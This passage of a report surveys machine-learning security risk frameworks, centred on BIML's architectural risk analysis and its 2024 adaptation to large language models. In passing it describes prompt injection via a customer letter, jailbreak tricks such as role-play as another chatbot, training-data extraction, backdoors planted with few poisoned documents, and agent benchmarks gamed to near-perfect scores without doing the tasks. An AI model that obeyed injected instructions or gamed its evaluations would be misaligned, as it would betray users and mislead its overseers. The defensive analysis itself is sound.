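Ernesto Damiani, a member of ENISA's working group, developed a related method with Lara Mauri. They presented it in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) and again in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Mauri and Damiani started with the assets at each stage of a system's life and asked how each one could fail, whereas Rehberger had started with STRIDE's six threats and looked for examples of each.

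This first step uses failure mode and effects analysis, a reliability engineering technique for listing the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure. The analysts then identify which security property the failure would violate. Each property has a matching STRIDE threat. For example, tampering violates integrity, and denial of service violates availability.

For example, the labelled mail that trains a spam filter could have many wrong labels. This failure violates integrity, which corresponds to tampering, so the analysts look for people who could change the labels. The mail could also disappear, which violates availability, so they ask who could delete it and whether the company has a copy.

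An analyst who asked how Husky AI's training pictures could fail might well think of the snow, but would then have trouble matching the problem to a STRIDE threat. Nobody tampered with the pictures, and no other threat fits any better. The analyst could stretch the meaning of tampering or drop the problem. STRIDE-AI therefore gives analysts a good chance of noticing accidents, but its last step still describes failures in terms of attacks.

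### Putting numbers on the risks

Rehberger could not use any of these lists to decide whether to add a log or limit queries first. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, by Jakub Breier, Adrian Baldwin and colleagues (2020), proposed a way to set such priorities. Assessors decide how important each asset and task is, then consider factors concerning the data, the model and the security controls. Each factor has weights for how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a score for how well the organization has put it into practice. The result describes the overall state of the organization's security and identifies weak or missing measures.

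In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Ron Bitton, Nadav Maman and colleagues (2021) scored attacks instead. They asked security experts to judge the attributes of attacks and combined the judgements using the analytic hierarchy process, a general method for turning comparisons into weights.

In its standard form, the experts compare two attributes at a time and say how many times more important one is than the other. Their answers fill a table $A$, in which the entry $a_{ij}$ compares attribute $i$ with attribute $j$. The weights $w$ are the solution of

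$$A\,w = \lambda_{\max}\,w$$

scaled so that they add up to 1, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest number for which a solution exists. If an attack has a value $x_i$ on each attribute, its score is

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,x_i$$

As an invented example, suppose the attributes are the damage an attack does, how little access it needs and how easy it is. If experts judge damage to be three times as important as access and six times as important as ease, and access to be twice as important as ease, the weights are 0.67 for damage, 0.22 for access and 0.11 for ease. If a second group of experts judges damage to be nine times as important as either of the others, the weights become 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

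| Attack | Damage | Little access needed | Ease | Score, first group | Score, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly raising a model's sampling temperature | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Fooling a model through its public interface | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The two groups agree about both attacks but rank them in opposite orders because they disagree about how much each attribute matters. The method checks each expert's comparisons for contradictions. If the comparisons are perfectly consistent, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of attributes, and otherwise it is larger. Both groups pass this check. Shostack's complaint that DREAD made judgement look like calculation applies to some extent here too, although this method at least makes the experts' priorities visible.

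Bitton and colleagues also added attacks on machine learning to MulVAL, a program that uses facts about a network and its weaknesses to work out the routes an attacker could follow. For Husky AI, such a program could link a stolen login key to a replaced model file and then to wrong answers. Linking the steps fits Microsoft and MITRE's description of how attackers work better than scoring each step separately.

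A more recent attempt is *FRAME* (2025) by Avishag Shapira, Simon Shigol and Asaf Shabtai, the last of whom had also worked with Bitton. It estimates risk from the setting in which a system runs, the characteristics of different attacks, and the results of earlier research on them. It scores how feasible each attack is and uses a language model to adapt the assessment to the particular system. The owner needs to understand the system but not attacks on machine learning. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six real applications and found that its results agreed closely with those of experts.

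FRAME supplies much of the context that Microsoft's fixed ratings lack. But agreement with experts doesn't show that its scores predict real attacks, since the experts may be wrong. Scores based on earlier research can also go out of date quickly. For example, anyone who had used Raff and colleagues' 33% success rate to score commercial image services would have had to rescore them after Liu and colleagues' attack.

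### How the methods compare

The methods that rate or score risks deal almost entirely with attacks, and those that include accidents don't score them. One likely reason is that researchers measure how often attacks succeed, which provides a basis for scores. Nobody has comparable figures for accidents, such as a classifier learning to detect snow instead of its intended target.

| Analysis | Unit of analysis | Accidental failure | Ranking | Controls |
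|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIML | Component, plus the whole system | Included throughout | Top ten, without scores | 26, with specific ones for 18 risks |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Type of failure | Six types, listed separately | None | None |
| Marshall and colleagues | Review question and type of attack | A few questions | Severity for all but one attack | Suggested for every attack |
| MITRE, first version | Attacker's technique | Left out | None | None |
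| ENISA, 2020 | Asset and stage of the life cycle | Separate categories, with some overlap | None | Left to later work |
| STRIDE-AI | Way an asset can fail | Considered at first, then expressed as threats | None in the STRIDE step | Meant to help people choose them |
| Breier and colleagues | Factor in an organization's defences | Not the focus | Weighted scores | Scores those already in place |
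| Bitton and colleagues | Attack and route through a network | Left out | Severity from experts' comparisons | Not part of the score |
| FRAME | Attack on a particular system | Left out | Risk score that includes feasibility | Not part of the score |
| Husky AI | Asset, using STRIDE | Left out | Informal notes on priority | Status noted for each threat |

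## Whether engineers could use the catalogue

Adam Shostack reviewed BIML's report on the Shostack + Friends Blog in February 2020, a month after reviewing Microsoft's documents. He called it an important step and said it followed his four-question framework for threat modelling: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? BIML's drawing covers the first question, its 78 risks cover the second, and its controls partly cover the third. The fourth is much harder for anyone to answer.

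### Shostack's complaints

Shostack was puzzled about which problems belonged under [raw:1:data confidentiality] and which under [raw:3:storage], since he expected storage to include confidentiality. McGraw and colleagues had different problems in mind. The confidentiality entry is about a trained model that reveals its data to people who query it, while the storage entry is about who has access to the data and why. A hospital would need different measures for each, since access controls on patient files don't prevent membership inference and adding noise during training doesn't stop somebody from copying the files. But most of the storage entry is about attackers who control public data sources, which is the subject of [raw:2:trustworthiness]. Shostack was right that entries overlap, but storage and trustworthiness would have been a better example.

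He acknowledged that if BIML had also gone through the data flows, he would have worried less about overlap but more about redundancy. Rehberger ran into redundancy among the threats that Microsoft's tool proposed for Husky AI.

Shostack also thought the entries were too different from each other. Some looked like things an attacker could do (text encoding), some like things that could go wrong (storage), and some like the effects of things going wrong (legal). His first example is doubtful, because [raw:7:text encoding] only covers what happens when a system that expects ASCII receives Unicode. An attacker could cause this deliberately, but a customer could also cause it by entering a name with an accented letter.

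The general complaint is fair. A manager who is asked for money will want to know the cause of a problem, what would happen and what it would cost the company. BIML's entries rarely contain all three, so engineers have to add what is missing, as in these invented examples.

| Entry | What BIML provides | What an engineer might add |
|---|---|---|
| [raw:3:storage] | Too many people can reach the data | A contractor could relabel 500 pictures, and retraining would take two weeks |
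| [raw:4:legal] | Copyrighted text may end up in the model | The company's web crawler ignores licences |
| [raw:7:text encoding] | The system may misread unexpected characters | Customers with accented names would disappear from search results |
| [raw:11:time] | An attacker can delay data | A trading model would buy at an old price |

Some of the names are confusing too. Shostack noticed that "trustworthiness" meant tampering with input data and that "encoding integrity" seemed to be about choosing data. The second name is worse than he suggested, because BIML used it for two entries. The entry [raw:5:encoding integrity] covers raw data that don't represent the task, with racism in facial recognition as the example, while the entry in BIML's top ten covers problems with how engineers filter and convert data. Shostack had just complained that Microsoft said little about bias. BIML did cover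 it, but an engineer searching for bias would probably not look under "encoding integrity".

#### Three lists or one

Shostack counted three lists (the top ten risks, the 78 risks and the ten system-wide risks) and asked BIML to explain how they were connected. The ten system-wide risks are part of the 78. He joked that one of the lists of ten should have 11 entries so that people could tell them apart. He later added a correction and an apology, because BIML had taken the top ten from the 78 and tagged each one with the entries it came from.

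The tags in the top ten point to 16 entries, none of which is a system-wide risk. A team could therefore work through the whole top ten without asking whether its analysts have time to check the alarms its model raises [system:6:cry wolf].

#### An analysis or a tool

Shostack's main question was when and how anyone was supposed to use the long list. He asked whether BIML had in mind a series of meetings where senior engineers would discuss the threats.

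McGraw and colleagues said they wrote the report mostly to organize their own thinking, but expected it to help machine learning engineers, security staff, and machine learning security specialists. They called their list of risks "somewhat dauntingly large" and expected readers to use it as a reference. They did not say who should attend a review, how long it should take, or what it should produce.

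At ten minutes per risk, a team of four would need 13 hours to go through all 78 risks, or 52 hours of staff time. The 16 entries behind the top ten would take two hours and 40 minutes. A team can also skip entries that don't apply, such as those on online learning if its model is frozen. In slides for a 2023 talk, McGraw described an ARA as "more intense than an attack-based approach", so BIML seems to have accepted the extra work.

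Shostack concluded that BIML had produced an analysis rather than a tool for doing analyses, and that somebody could build a tool from it. He thought the list was more like a library than a prompt such as STRIDE, whose six words a reviewer can memorize. He pointed out that Elevation of Privilege, a card game for finding threats, also has 78 threat cards, and suggested that BIML's list needed its own deck.

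Building a card game might not be very hard, because many entries already contain questions for the reader, including six of the first 11 on raw data. "Who has access to the data pool, and why?" would fit on a card. Other entries would need rewriting. For example, [raw:11:time] ends with "Plan around it", which gives the players little to discuss.

Shostack saw all these problems as questions of usability, which researchers can test. He predicted that the list would work best for specialists in machine learning security, the smallest of BIML's three audiences and presumably the one that needs it least. No such test is known, although a company could have run one privately. His prediction and BIML's expectation that engineers would find the list useful therefore remain guesses.

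### Who has used it

People have cited and taught BIML's work, but they have mostly taken other parts of it than the list of 78 risks.

Carnegie Mellon University's spring 2025 course on machine learning in production, for example, had a lecture called *Security and Privacy*. The students' reading included BIML's article on the top ten risks, and a slide headed "Where to worry about security?" showed BIML's drawing. For the threat modelling exercise, though, students drew the data flows of a dashcam system and applied STRIDE. The lecturers warned them that STRIDE can produce a long list of threats, not all of them critical, and that finishing it doesn't mean they have found everything. Both warnings also apply to BIML's list, which is 13 times as long as STRIDE's.

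The research organization RAND made more direct use of BIML. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a guide and a tool that recommends security controls based on their answers to questions. This is roughly what Shostack wanted somebody to build. The part of the guide republished as RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) is based on BIML's six kinds of attack. RAND scored attacks for difficulty and consequences on a scale from low to high, which BIML had not done. An attack is "low" in difficulty if it needs little skill or money and uses tools that are easy to get, and "high" if it needs, for example, access to the model's parameters.

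RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists BIML's attack taxonomy and Microsoft's guide by Marshall and colleagues, but not BIML's risk analysis. RAND's guide is the most prominent use of BIML's work by an outside body, and it uses the part that most resembles others' earlier work. One likely reason is that six categories of attack are easier to score and fit into a questionnaire than the risk analysis's 78 mixed entries.

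Other frameworks resemble BIML's, but that doesn't show that anyone copied it. Databricks (2025), a data software company, organizes its *AI Security Framework* by component, starting with raw data, data preparation and datasets. It adds components that BIML left out, such as data catalogue governance and model management. A second RAND project is even closer to BIML's approach. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) set out to move beyond attack taxonomies by breaking generative AI systems into components, from the training data to the user interface. They found 31 classes of vulnerability and recommended assessing risks component by component. They also concluded that training data carry the greatest overall risk, which is much the same as what McGraw and colleagues had said about data in 2020.

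Academic surveys show less sign of BIML's influence. Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, reviewed 141 papers and agreed with BIML that security problems can come from defects in a system as well as from attacks. They compared their survey with 12 earlier ones and judged that none covered secure development practices. BIML's report was not among the 12, perhaps because it is not a literature survey. Of the 52 papers they found on security threats, 15 were about data, 30 about models and only seven about whole systems, so the shortage of work on whole systems that BIML had complained about remained.

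None of this shows that an engineer has changed a design because of the list. BIML itself is the clearest user. It adopted Shostack's name for the list and, according to its *BIML Results*, adapted the 78 risks to large language models in 2024. No published review of a real product is known to work through the 78 risks. That is weak evidence of disuse, because companies rarely publish their design reviews, but it means outsiders cannot learn from their experience.

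### Whether the list meets a need

The best-known evidence that engineers needed help is *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft. They interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of them large, and tried to speak to both a developer and a security specialist at each. In the introduction they wrote that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and Microsoft and MITRE later repeated this figure. In the detailed results, however, three government organizations did not answer the question satisfactorily, and 22 of the other 25 said they lacked tools. The two shares are nearly the same, at 89% and 88%.

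Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said the main threats were still targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed popular software such as TensorFlow was already hardened against them. People like these might well benefit from a list of what can go wrong.

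The interviews also asked which attack would hurt each organization most.

| Attack | Organizations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Any of five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

These answers total 29, although 28 organizations were supposed to choose one each, so the numbers are approximate. They fit BIML's emphasis on data better than its decision to put adversarial examples first. They also reflect what people had heard of. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues thought poisoning's ranking might be due to the fame of the chatbot Tay.

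BIML's list suits some of these organizations much better than others. Only two had built their systems from scratch. Another 16 used standard software to build their own models, and ten relied on services hosted by companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An organization that only sends queries to somebody else's model has little control over the model's training data, learning algorithm or tests. It can act mainly on the risks to inputs, outputs and the whole system, which make up 22 of the 78. It could ask the supplier about the others, but the interviews suggest that many customers expected the supplier to take care of security.

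#### Where attacks happen

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied attacks instead of opinions. They collected 89 scenarios, although their counts by source add up to 88: 15 from MITRE's ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from research papers. Attackers most often targeted the testing, inference, training and data collection phases.

BIML has entries for all four, so its components at least cover the right parts of the system. An attack taxonomy limited to a finished model would have missed some of them. But the result doesn't settle whether data are the most important thing to protect, because incident databases may omit successful poisoning attacks, which are harder to notice than a deployed system being fooled.

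Tidjon and Khomh also examined 854 software projects used for machine learning. TensorFlow and OpenCV, an image-processing library, were among the projects where vulnerabilities were most prominent. Popular projects get more scrutiny, however, which raises the number of reported problems. The most common problems were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and faults that let an attacker stop a program from working. A buffer overflow is a bug in McGraw's terms, and BIML was looking for flaws, so a team that addressed all 78 risks would still have to update its libraries and check them for known bugs.

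Most of BIML's entries can do harm without an attacker. This is the most unusual feature of the list, and neither study tests it. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues limited their interviews to failures caused by an attacker, and Tidjon and Khomh collected attacks. Neither study would have counted a company whose classifier had learned to detect snow by accident, so they can't show whether listing accidents alongside attacks helps engineers.

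#### Too many frameworks

By 2026 engineers had plenty of guidance to choose from. Fortune (2026) reported in April that most organizations were still not ready for known AI security problems, and described overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations with "little agreement on where to start". A new list could help in 2020 because engineers had fewer alternatives. For a team that already has lists from NIST, MITRE and its cloud provider, the best reason to spend 13 hours on BIML's would be evidence that it helps engineers find problems they would miss with the others.

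### No security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) has since explained why evidence about security is hard to get. In the newsletter announcing its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), published in May, BIML argued that maximizing an AI system's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, cannot make the system secure. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the paper's summary in *On AI Security* (2026) and called it a "good report".

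BIML argued, in part, that benchmarks are bad tests. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may score well because it has memorized them. BIML also cited research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task. These faults are serious, but they are also reasons to build better benchmarks, for example by keeping the questions secret.

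The stronger part of the case is that security is an emergent property, which means it depends on how a whole system fits together. Adding a badge reader to the door lock with the Trojan face recognition model makes the building much safer, but no test of the model alone could detect the improvement. BIML also pointed out that a model can be good at security tasks, such as finding bugs in code, without being secure itself.

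Measurement can still be useful. A failed test is informative, as McGraw said of penetration tests in 2004, and some narrow properties can be measured quite well, such as how often one attack succeeds against two different defences. But an engineer can't add such results together to get a measure of overall security.

BIML's alternative comes from the history of software security, which moved from penetration testing to code analysis and ARA, and then to standards for how companies work. Its example is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a record of companies' security activities that McGraw helped create. BIML thought a similar approach would probably work for AI. In the meantime, it advised companies to use good assurance processes and clean up their "WHAT piles", its name for the data that models learn from. In BIML's view, AI security in 2026 was where software security had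 been in 1998, with most people talking about prompt injection and friendly attacks on finished systems, as they had once talked about buffer overflows and penetration tests.

#### Whether anyone can show that an ARA works

A company can use a standard like BSIMM to check whether it does design reviews, but not whether the reviews do any good. The lock company could complete every review and still sell a lock that opens for a stranger in glasses. An ARA is supposed to improve security, so if security can't be measured, BIML might seem to have made its own method impossible to test.

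Researchers can get some evidence from what happens after companies adopt a process. Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in 2002 to fix security bugs, and later developed its Security Development Lifecycle from that experience. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues report that SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer reported vulnerabilities than the 2000 version, and Windows Vista 45% fewer than Windows XP. These figures are encouraging, but the products differed in many other ways and the process combined many practices, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from design reviews.

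A fairer comparison would assign systems to an ARA at random and count serious incidents, but it would have to be large. Let $p_1$ be the share of systems that have an incident in a year without an ARA, and $p_2$ the share with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

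systems. If an ARA cut incidents from 10% to 5%, that would be about 430 systems in each group, or 860 in total. Few companies have that many, and fewer would agree to leave half of them unreviewed.

Testing the review itself would take far fewer resources. Researchers could plant ten flaws in a design and give it to several teams, some with BIML's list, some with STRIDE and some with neither. They would count the flaws found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Mbaka and Tuma's experiment with 45 students shows that this sort of study is practical, and recruiting from all three of BIML's audiences would also test Shostack's prediction. BIML's objections to benchmarks would apply only partly, because the study would score the review rather than an AI system. The researchers would need a new design each time, though, or teams could look up the answers.

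Even a single company can get a rough idea of what its reviewers missed. McGraw's ambiguity analysis already has two analysts study a design separately. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total number of flaws is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one analyst finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six of them are the same. The estimated total is 20 flaws. Together the analysts have found 16, so about four probably remain undiscovered.

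This estimate works only if the analysts search independently and all the flaws are about equally easy to find. A shared list breaks the first condition. If both analysts worked from the BIML-78 and nine of their flaws were the same, they would have found 13 in total and the estimate would also be about 13. They would conclude that they had found nearly all the flaws, but they might have missed flaws that aren't on the list.

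## The same method applied to large language models

On 24 January 2024 BIML published a second ARA, of systems built on large language models. McGraw and three colleagues adapted the BIML-78 into a list of 81 risks. They placed 23 of these inside the foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one company trains and others build products on. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) called those 23 black-box issues, because the people who build the products can't see how the supplier dealt with them.

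### What moved into the black box

The generic system of 2020 had nine components, and BIML wrote about them as if one team controlled them all. When BIML redrew the system for language models, it put four of the nine inside the supplier's box. McGraw's examples in Decipher's *Q&A* were choosing the training set, dividing it up and deciding when the model is finished, so the four are probably dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. Together, these had 33 of the 78 risks in 2020.

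Suppose an insurance company rents a model to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about claims. The company writes the instructions, picks the documents the assistant can search and decides who checks its answers. The insurer can't find out whether the training data included out-of-date policies, or whether anyone tested the model on insurance questions.

The supplier's part also has several stages. As McGraw explained to Farrow, the model first learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of unlabeled text. People then train it on examples of the answers they want. Finally, the supplier writes standing instructions that steer the finished model without changing its parameters. The insurer adds its own instructions, so two companies are configuring the same model, and one may not know what the other wrote.

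Some builders fine-tune the model on their own data and think of the result as theirs. McGraw told TechTarget that such steps don't remove the risks in the black box but "hide them even further". The poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues support his claim for backdoors, many of which survived later training on clean data. His claim is less convincing for ordinary mistakes, which an insurer might well reduce by training the model on correct policies.

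Outsiders can struggle to establish basic facts about a model. OpenAI had stopped publishing the size of its models and training data, and McGraw said he got his numbers by "fishing around a lot". He told Farrow that GPT-4 had 1.4 trillion parameters and used the same figure for its training data, but told Decipher that current models in general had 1.7 trillion connections and 14 trillion training examples.

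### The case for an ingredients list

BIML concluded that governments should regulate foundation models, which McGraw admitted was an unusual position for him. In the report's summary, reproduced in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), BIML argued that customers had no useful measurements for choosing between models. Most couldn't avoid the problem by training their own. The companies that had scraped the web early were now keeping their data to themselves, which BIML called data feudalism.

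BIML wanted regulators to address foundation models before their uses, according to its press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2024). Rules for an insurer using a model wouldn't help much if the supplier had made the important decisions. BIML attached a suggestion for regulators to each of the 23 risks. The basic idea, which McGraw compared to the label on a can of food, was that a supplier would have to disclose what data went into the model and how it was fine-tuned. A customer could then ask why the data included 4chan.

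A label like this would help with some risks more than others. The insurer could learn that a model's data ended in 2023, or that it included a site full of bad medical advice. But Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with only 250 bad documents, and a label that accurately listed "public web pages" wouldn't reveal them. Attackers might also use a more detailed label to choose which sites to poison. McGraw also accepted that knowing the ingredients doesn't explain how the model works.

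Somebody also has to check that the label is true. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) notes that *model cards*, the usual documents describing a model, rarely come with evidence that a program can verify, and proposes tying each security statement to a check. This is practical for statements about risks such as pickle, a common model file format that is unsafe to open if an attacker made the file, because a buyer can scan for pickle files. But a buyer has no comparable way to check a supplier's claim to have removed private data from trillions of tokens.

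The EU's AI Act includes a modest version of the idea, requiring companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them.

McGraw objected to the alternative, hiring friendly attackers to test models, mainly for the same reason he had objected to penetration testing in the 1990s. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* he was scathing about officials who thought such tests could make models secure. He was less fair to NIST when he told Farrow that it believed a system could be declared secure once the known attacks had failed against it. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, told Dark Reading that practically all the existing defences were "limited and incomplete".

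### The top tens of 2020 and 2024

BIML again picked ten risks as the most important. The table matches them with the 2020 list, though several matches are rough.

| 2024 rank | Risk | Closest risk in the 2020 top ten | Closest other entry from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recursive pollution | None | [raw:8:looping] |
| 2 | Data debt | Data trustworthiness (6) | |
| 3 | Improper use | Transfer learning attack (4), in part | [model:1:improper re-use] |
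| 4 | Black box opacity | None | [output:5:transparency] |
| 5 | Prompt manipulation | Adversarial examples (1) | |
| 6 | Poison in the data | Data poisoning (2) | |
| 7 | Reproducibility economics | Reproducibility (7) | |
| 8 | Data ownership | Data confidentiality (5), in part | [raw:4:legal] |
| 9 | Model trustworthiness | None | |
| 10 | Encoding integrity | Encoding integrity (9) | |

Three of the 2020 risks have no counterpart: online system manipulation, overfitting and output integrity. Online system manipulation was probably dropped because a foundation model doesn't normally change its parameters while people are talking to it. The omission of output integrity is harder to explain, since someone could still alter the assistant's answer before it reaches a customer.

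Reproducibility stayed in seventh place, but BIML's concern shifted from sloppy research in 2020 to cost by 2024. Nobody was going to spend $63 million, McGraw's estimate for GPT-4, on a second model to test whether different data would have made it safer.

Data debt is the bad material that a supplier collects in a huge scrape of the web and can't easily remove later. Improper use means applying a language model to a job it doesn't suit. McGraw and Farrow gave the example of medicine, which they said isn't really word prediction. That argument is weak, because how a system was trained doesn't settle what it can do. A hospital would learn more by testing the system on its own cases.

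The biggest change is that fewer of the top ten risks require an attacker. In 2020, six did, including the first five. In 2024, only prompt manipulation and data poisoning clearly did, and neither was in the first four. This made the 2024 top ten more like BIML's full 2020 list, in which about two thirds of the entries could do harm without an attacker.

### Recursive pollution

Recursive pollution happens when a model's bad output goes back into its own training data or another model's. BIML listed it as one of 13 risks to raw data in 2020 and ranked it as the top risk in 2024. BIML wrote that "ML systems should not eat their own output" and compared the practice to cannibalism.

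By then people were filling the web with text from language models, and BIML could cite an experiment on training models on such text. Ilia Shumailov, who had led the work on data-ordering attacks, circulated it in 2023 and published it in *Nature* in 2024, with Papernot among the co-authors. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. According to Popular Science's *AI trained on AI churns out gibberish garbage*, after nine more generations the output was gibberish that had essentially nothing to do with the original. One passage that began with medieval churches ended as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

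#### How rare facts disappear

The first things to go are rare ones, and simple counting is enough to show why. Suppose a million documents include three that mention an unusual side effect of a drug. A model learns from them and writes a million new documents, mentioning the side effect at the same rate on average. The number of mentions will vary by chance, and the probability of getting none is about

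$$e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

If that happens, the next model never learns about the side effect and can't mention it either. After ten rounds in which each model learns only from the one before, there is about a 60% chance that the side effect has vanished. A side effect mentioned in 100 of the original documents would almost certainly survive.

Real models can lose rare material faster because developers often choose settings that make likely words even more likely. In the earlier example with three candidate tokens, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the least likely token almost 50 times rarer.

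McGraw described this loss of correct but unusual material to Decipher as a bell curve losing its tails, along with the subtleties that experts argue about. He also compared recursive pollution to a guitar feeding back through an amplifier, which describes a different problem, the growth of a mistake. Shumailov's experiment is good evidence that unusual material disappears, while BIML's warnings were mostly about the other problem, wrong answers spreading.

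#### What happens when developers keep the real data

Developers can keep the original data, and doing so greatly reduces the degradation. Shumailov and his colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original text in each generation's training data.

The effect is easy to calculate for a model that only has to estimate how common a word is. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared error from using one batch of text. If every generation learns only from the latest batch, these errors add up, and the tenth model's squared error is $10\sigma^2$. Now suppose each generation learns from all the batches so far, starting with the real one. By generation $k$ the newest batch is only $1/k$ of the data, so its random error adds only $\sigma^2/k^2$. The total is

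$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\sigma^2 \approx 1.64\,\sigma^2$$

however many generations follow. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proved the same limit for a standard statistical method, linear regression, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They also found that small language models stopped deteriorating when new text was added to the old data instead of replacing it.

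This doesn't dispose of McGraw's guitar. The calculation assumes that errors are random and partly cancel out. Suppose instead that every model repeats a false claim one percentage point more often than its training data does. If each generation replaces the data, the tenth model is off by ten points. If each adds to it, the tenth is off by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10} \approx 2.9$$

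points. That is much better, but the error continues to grow, if more and more slowly. Somebody has to remove the false claim, and adding more of the same data won't do it.

McGraw told Farrow that any scrape of the web after 2021 was "pretty suspect". A developer can keep a copy from before then, but it will contain nothing about newer subjects, such as a drug approved in 2025. If most pages about that drug come from language models, there may be no clean data about it.

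McGraw warned in 2024 that the pollution could soon become impossible to control. Models have improved greatly since then, so a general collapse seems the wrong thing to worry about. There is better evidence of damage to models' knowledge of rare or recent facts, which a benchmark full of common questions would be poor at detecting.

In 2026 BIML still argued that pollution is a greater threat than poisoning, particularly when it is recursive, according to PulseAugur's *AI security experts debate recursive data pollution vs. poisoning threats*. In an article carried by longform.social, McGraw distinguished the two by intent. In the same article, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, described companies that feed their models stale emails, outdated manuals and conflicting databases from 13 different places. The insurer can address this kind of pollution, and could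 start by keeping the assistant's own answers out of the folders it searches.

### Whether BIML foresaw prompt injection

The 2020 list included the risk of mixing data with commands [system:9:API encoding]. This is a fair description of prompt injection, which got its name more than two years later.

But BIML named only the general class, which security engineers had known for years from attacks on databases. Programmers can largely prevent those attacks by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. If a customer's letter to the insurer contains the sentence "approve this claim", the model has to work out from the wording and position whether that is an order. Training can make it better at this but can't guarantee that it will be right.

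Nothing in BIML's 2020 drawing would have led a reviewer to this problem, because it showed inputs as things to be classified or translated and had no arrow for incoming instructions. The entry didn't predict the problem either, but it was useful because a reviewer who applied it to a language model would at least have asked where data and commands mix, and would have found that they mix everywhere.

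Prompt manipulation was fifth in BIML's 2024 list. The examples McGraw gave Farrow were tricks that users play themselves. In one, ChatGPT refused to talk like a pirate, then agreed after being told to pretend it was Google's Bard. Another used endless repetition of the word "poem", which is better known for making ChatGPT print pieces of its training data. An instruction hidden in somebody else's document is more dangerous, because the user may be honest and never see it.

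OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of software risks, puts prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language model applications, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows. Sensitive information disclosure is second and excessive agency (too much freedom to act) is third. OWASP's ranking differs from BIML's partly because OWASP writes for people who build applications, and they can't do much about the supplier's data. BIML has continued to complain, most recently in its May 2026 paper, that people talk too much about prompt injection. BIML's fifth place for prompt injection may be about right for an assistant that only chats, but it looks too low for one that reads strangers' letters and can also pay claims.

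### Component maps and agents

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) uses a component map. The *SAIF Risk Map* covers 15 risks and marks where each one is introduced, where it can be detected, and where it can be reduced. Four of the risks are listed below.

| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before collection, during processing or training, or in storage | Data filtering, training and evaluation, or the model's behaviour | Data cleaning, access controls and integrity checks |
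| Prompt injection | In the model itself, which may confuse instructions with data | Input handling and the model, during use | Filters on inputs and outputs, plus training and evaluation |
| Denial of service | The application, and sometimes the model | The application, during use | Limits on queries, input filters and load balancing |
| Rogue actions | When builders connect agents or plugins | The application, during use | Output checks, minimal permissions and perhaps human oversight |

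The three marks solve a problem with BIML's list, which puts the same Trojan model under three components and leaves the reader to work out the connection. They also show which mitigations a customer can't apply itself. The insurer depends on its supplier to mitigate data poisoning, because all of those mitigations come early in development, but it can decide on the permissions relevant to rogue actions itself.

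A mark under "mitigated" doesn't mean the mitigation works, though. Google recommends filters against prompt injection, but Vassilev told Dark Reading that malicious prompts can eventually get past any set of rules. Recursive pollution, which BIML considers the most serious risk, isn't among Google's 15 risks or OWASP's ten. The closest entry on either list is OWASP's on misinformation.

Google also offers a questionnaire, described in *SAIF Risk Assessment*, that covers training, access controls and agents, then reports a system's specific risks with suggested mitigations. Shostack had wanted something like this for the BIML-78.

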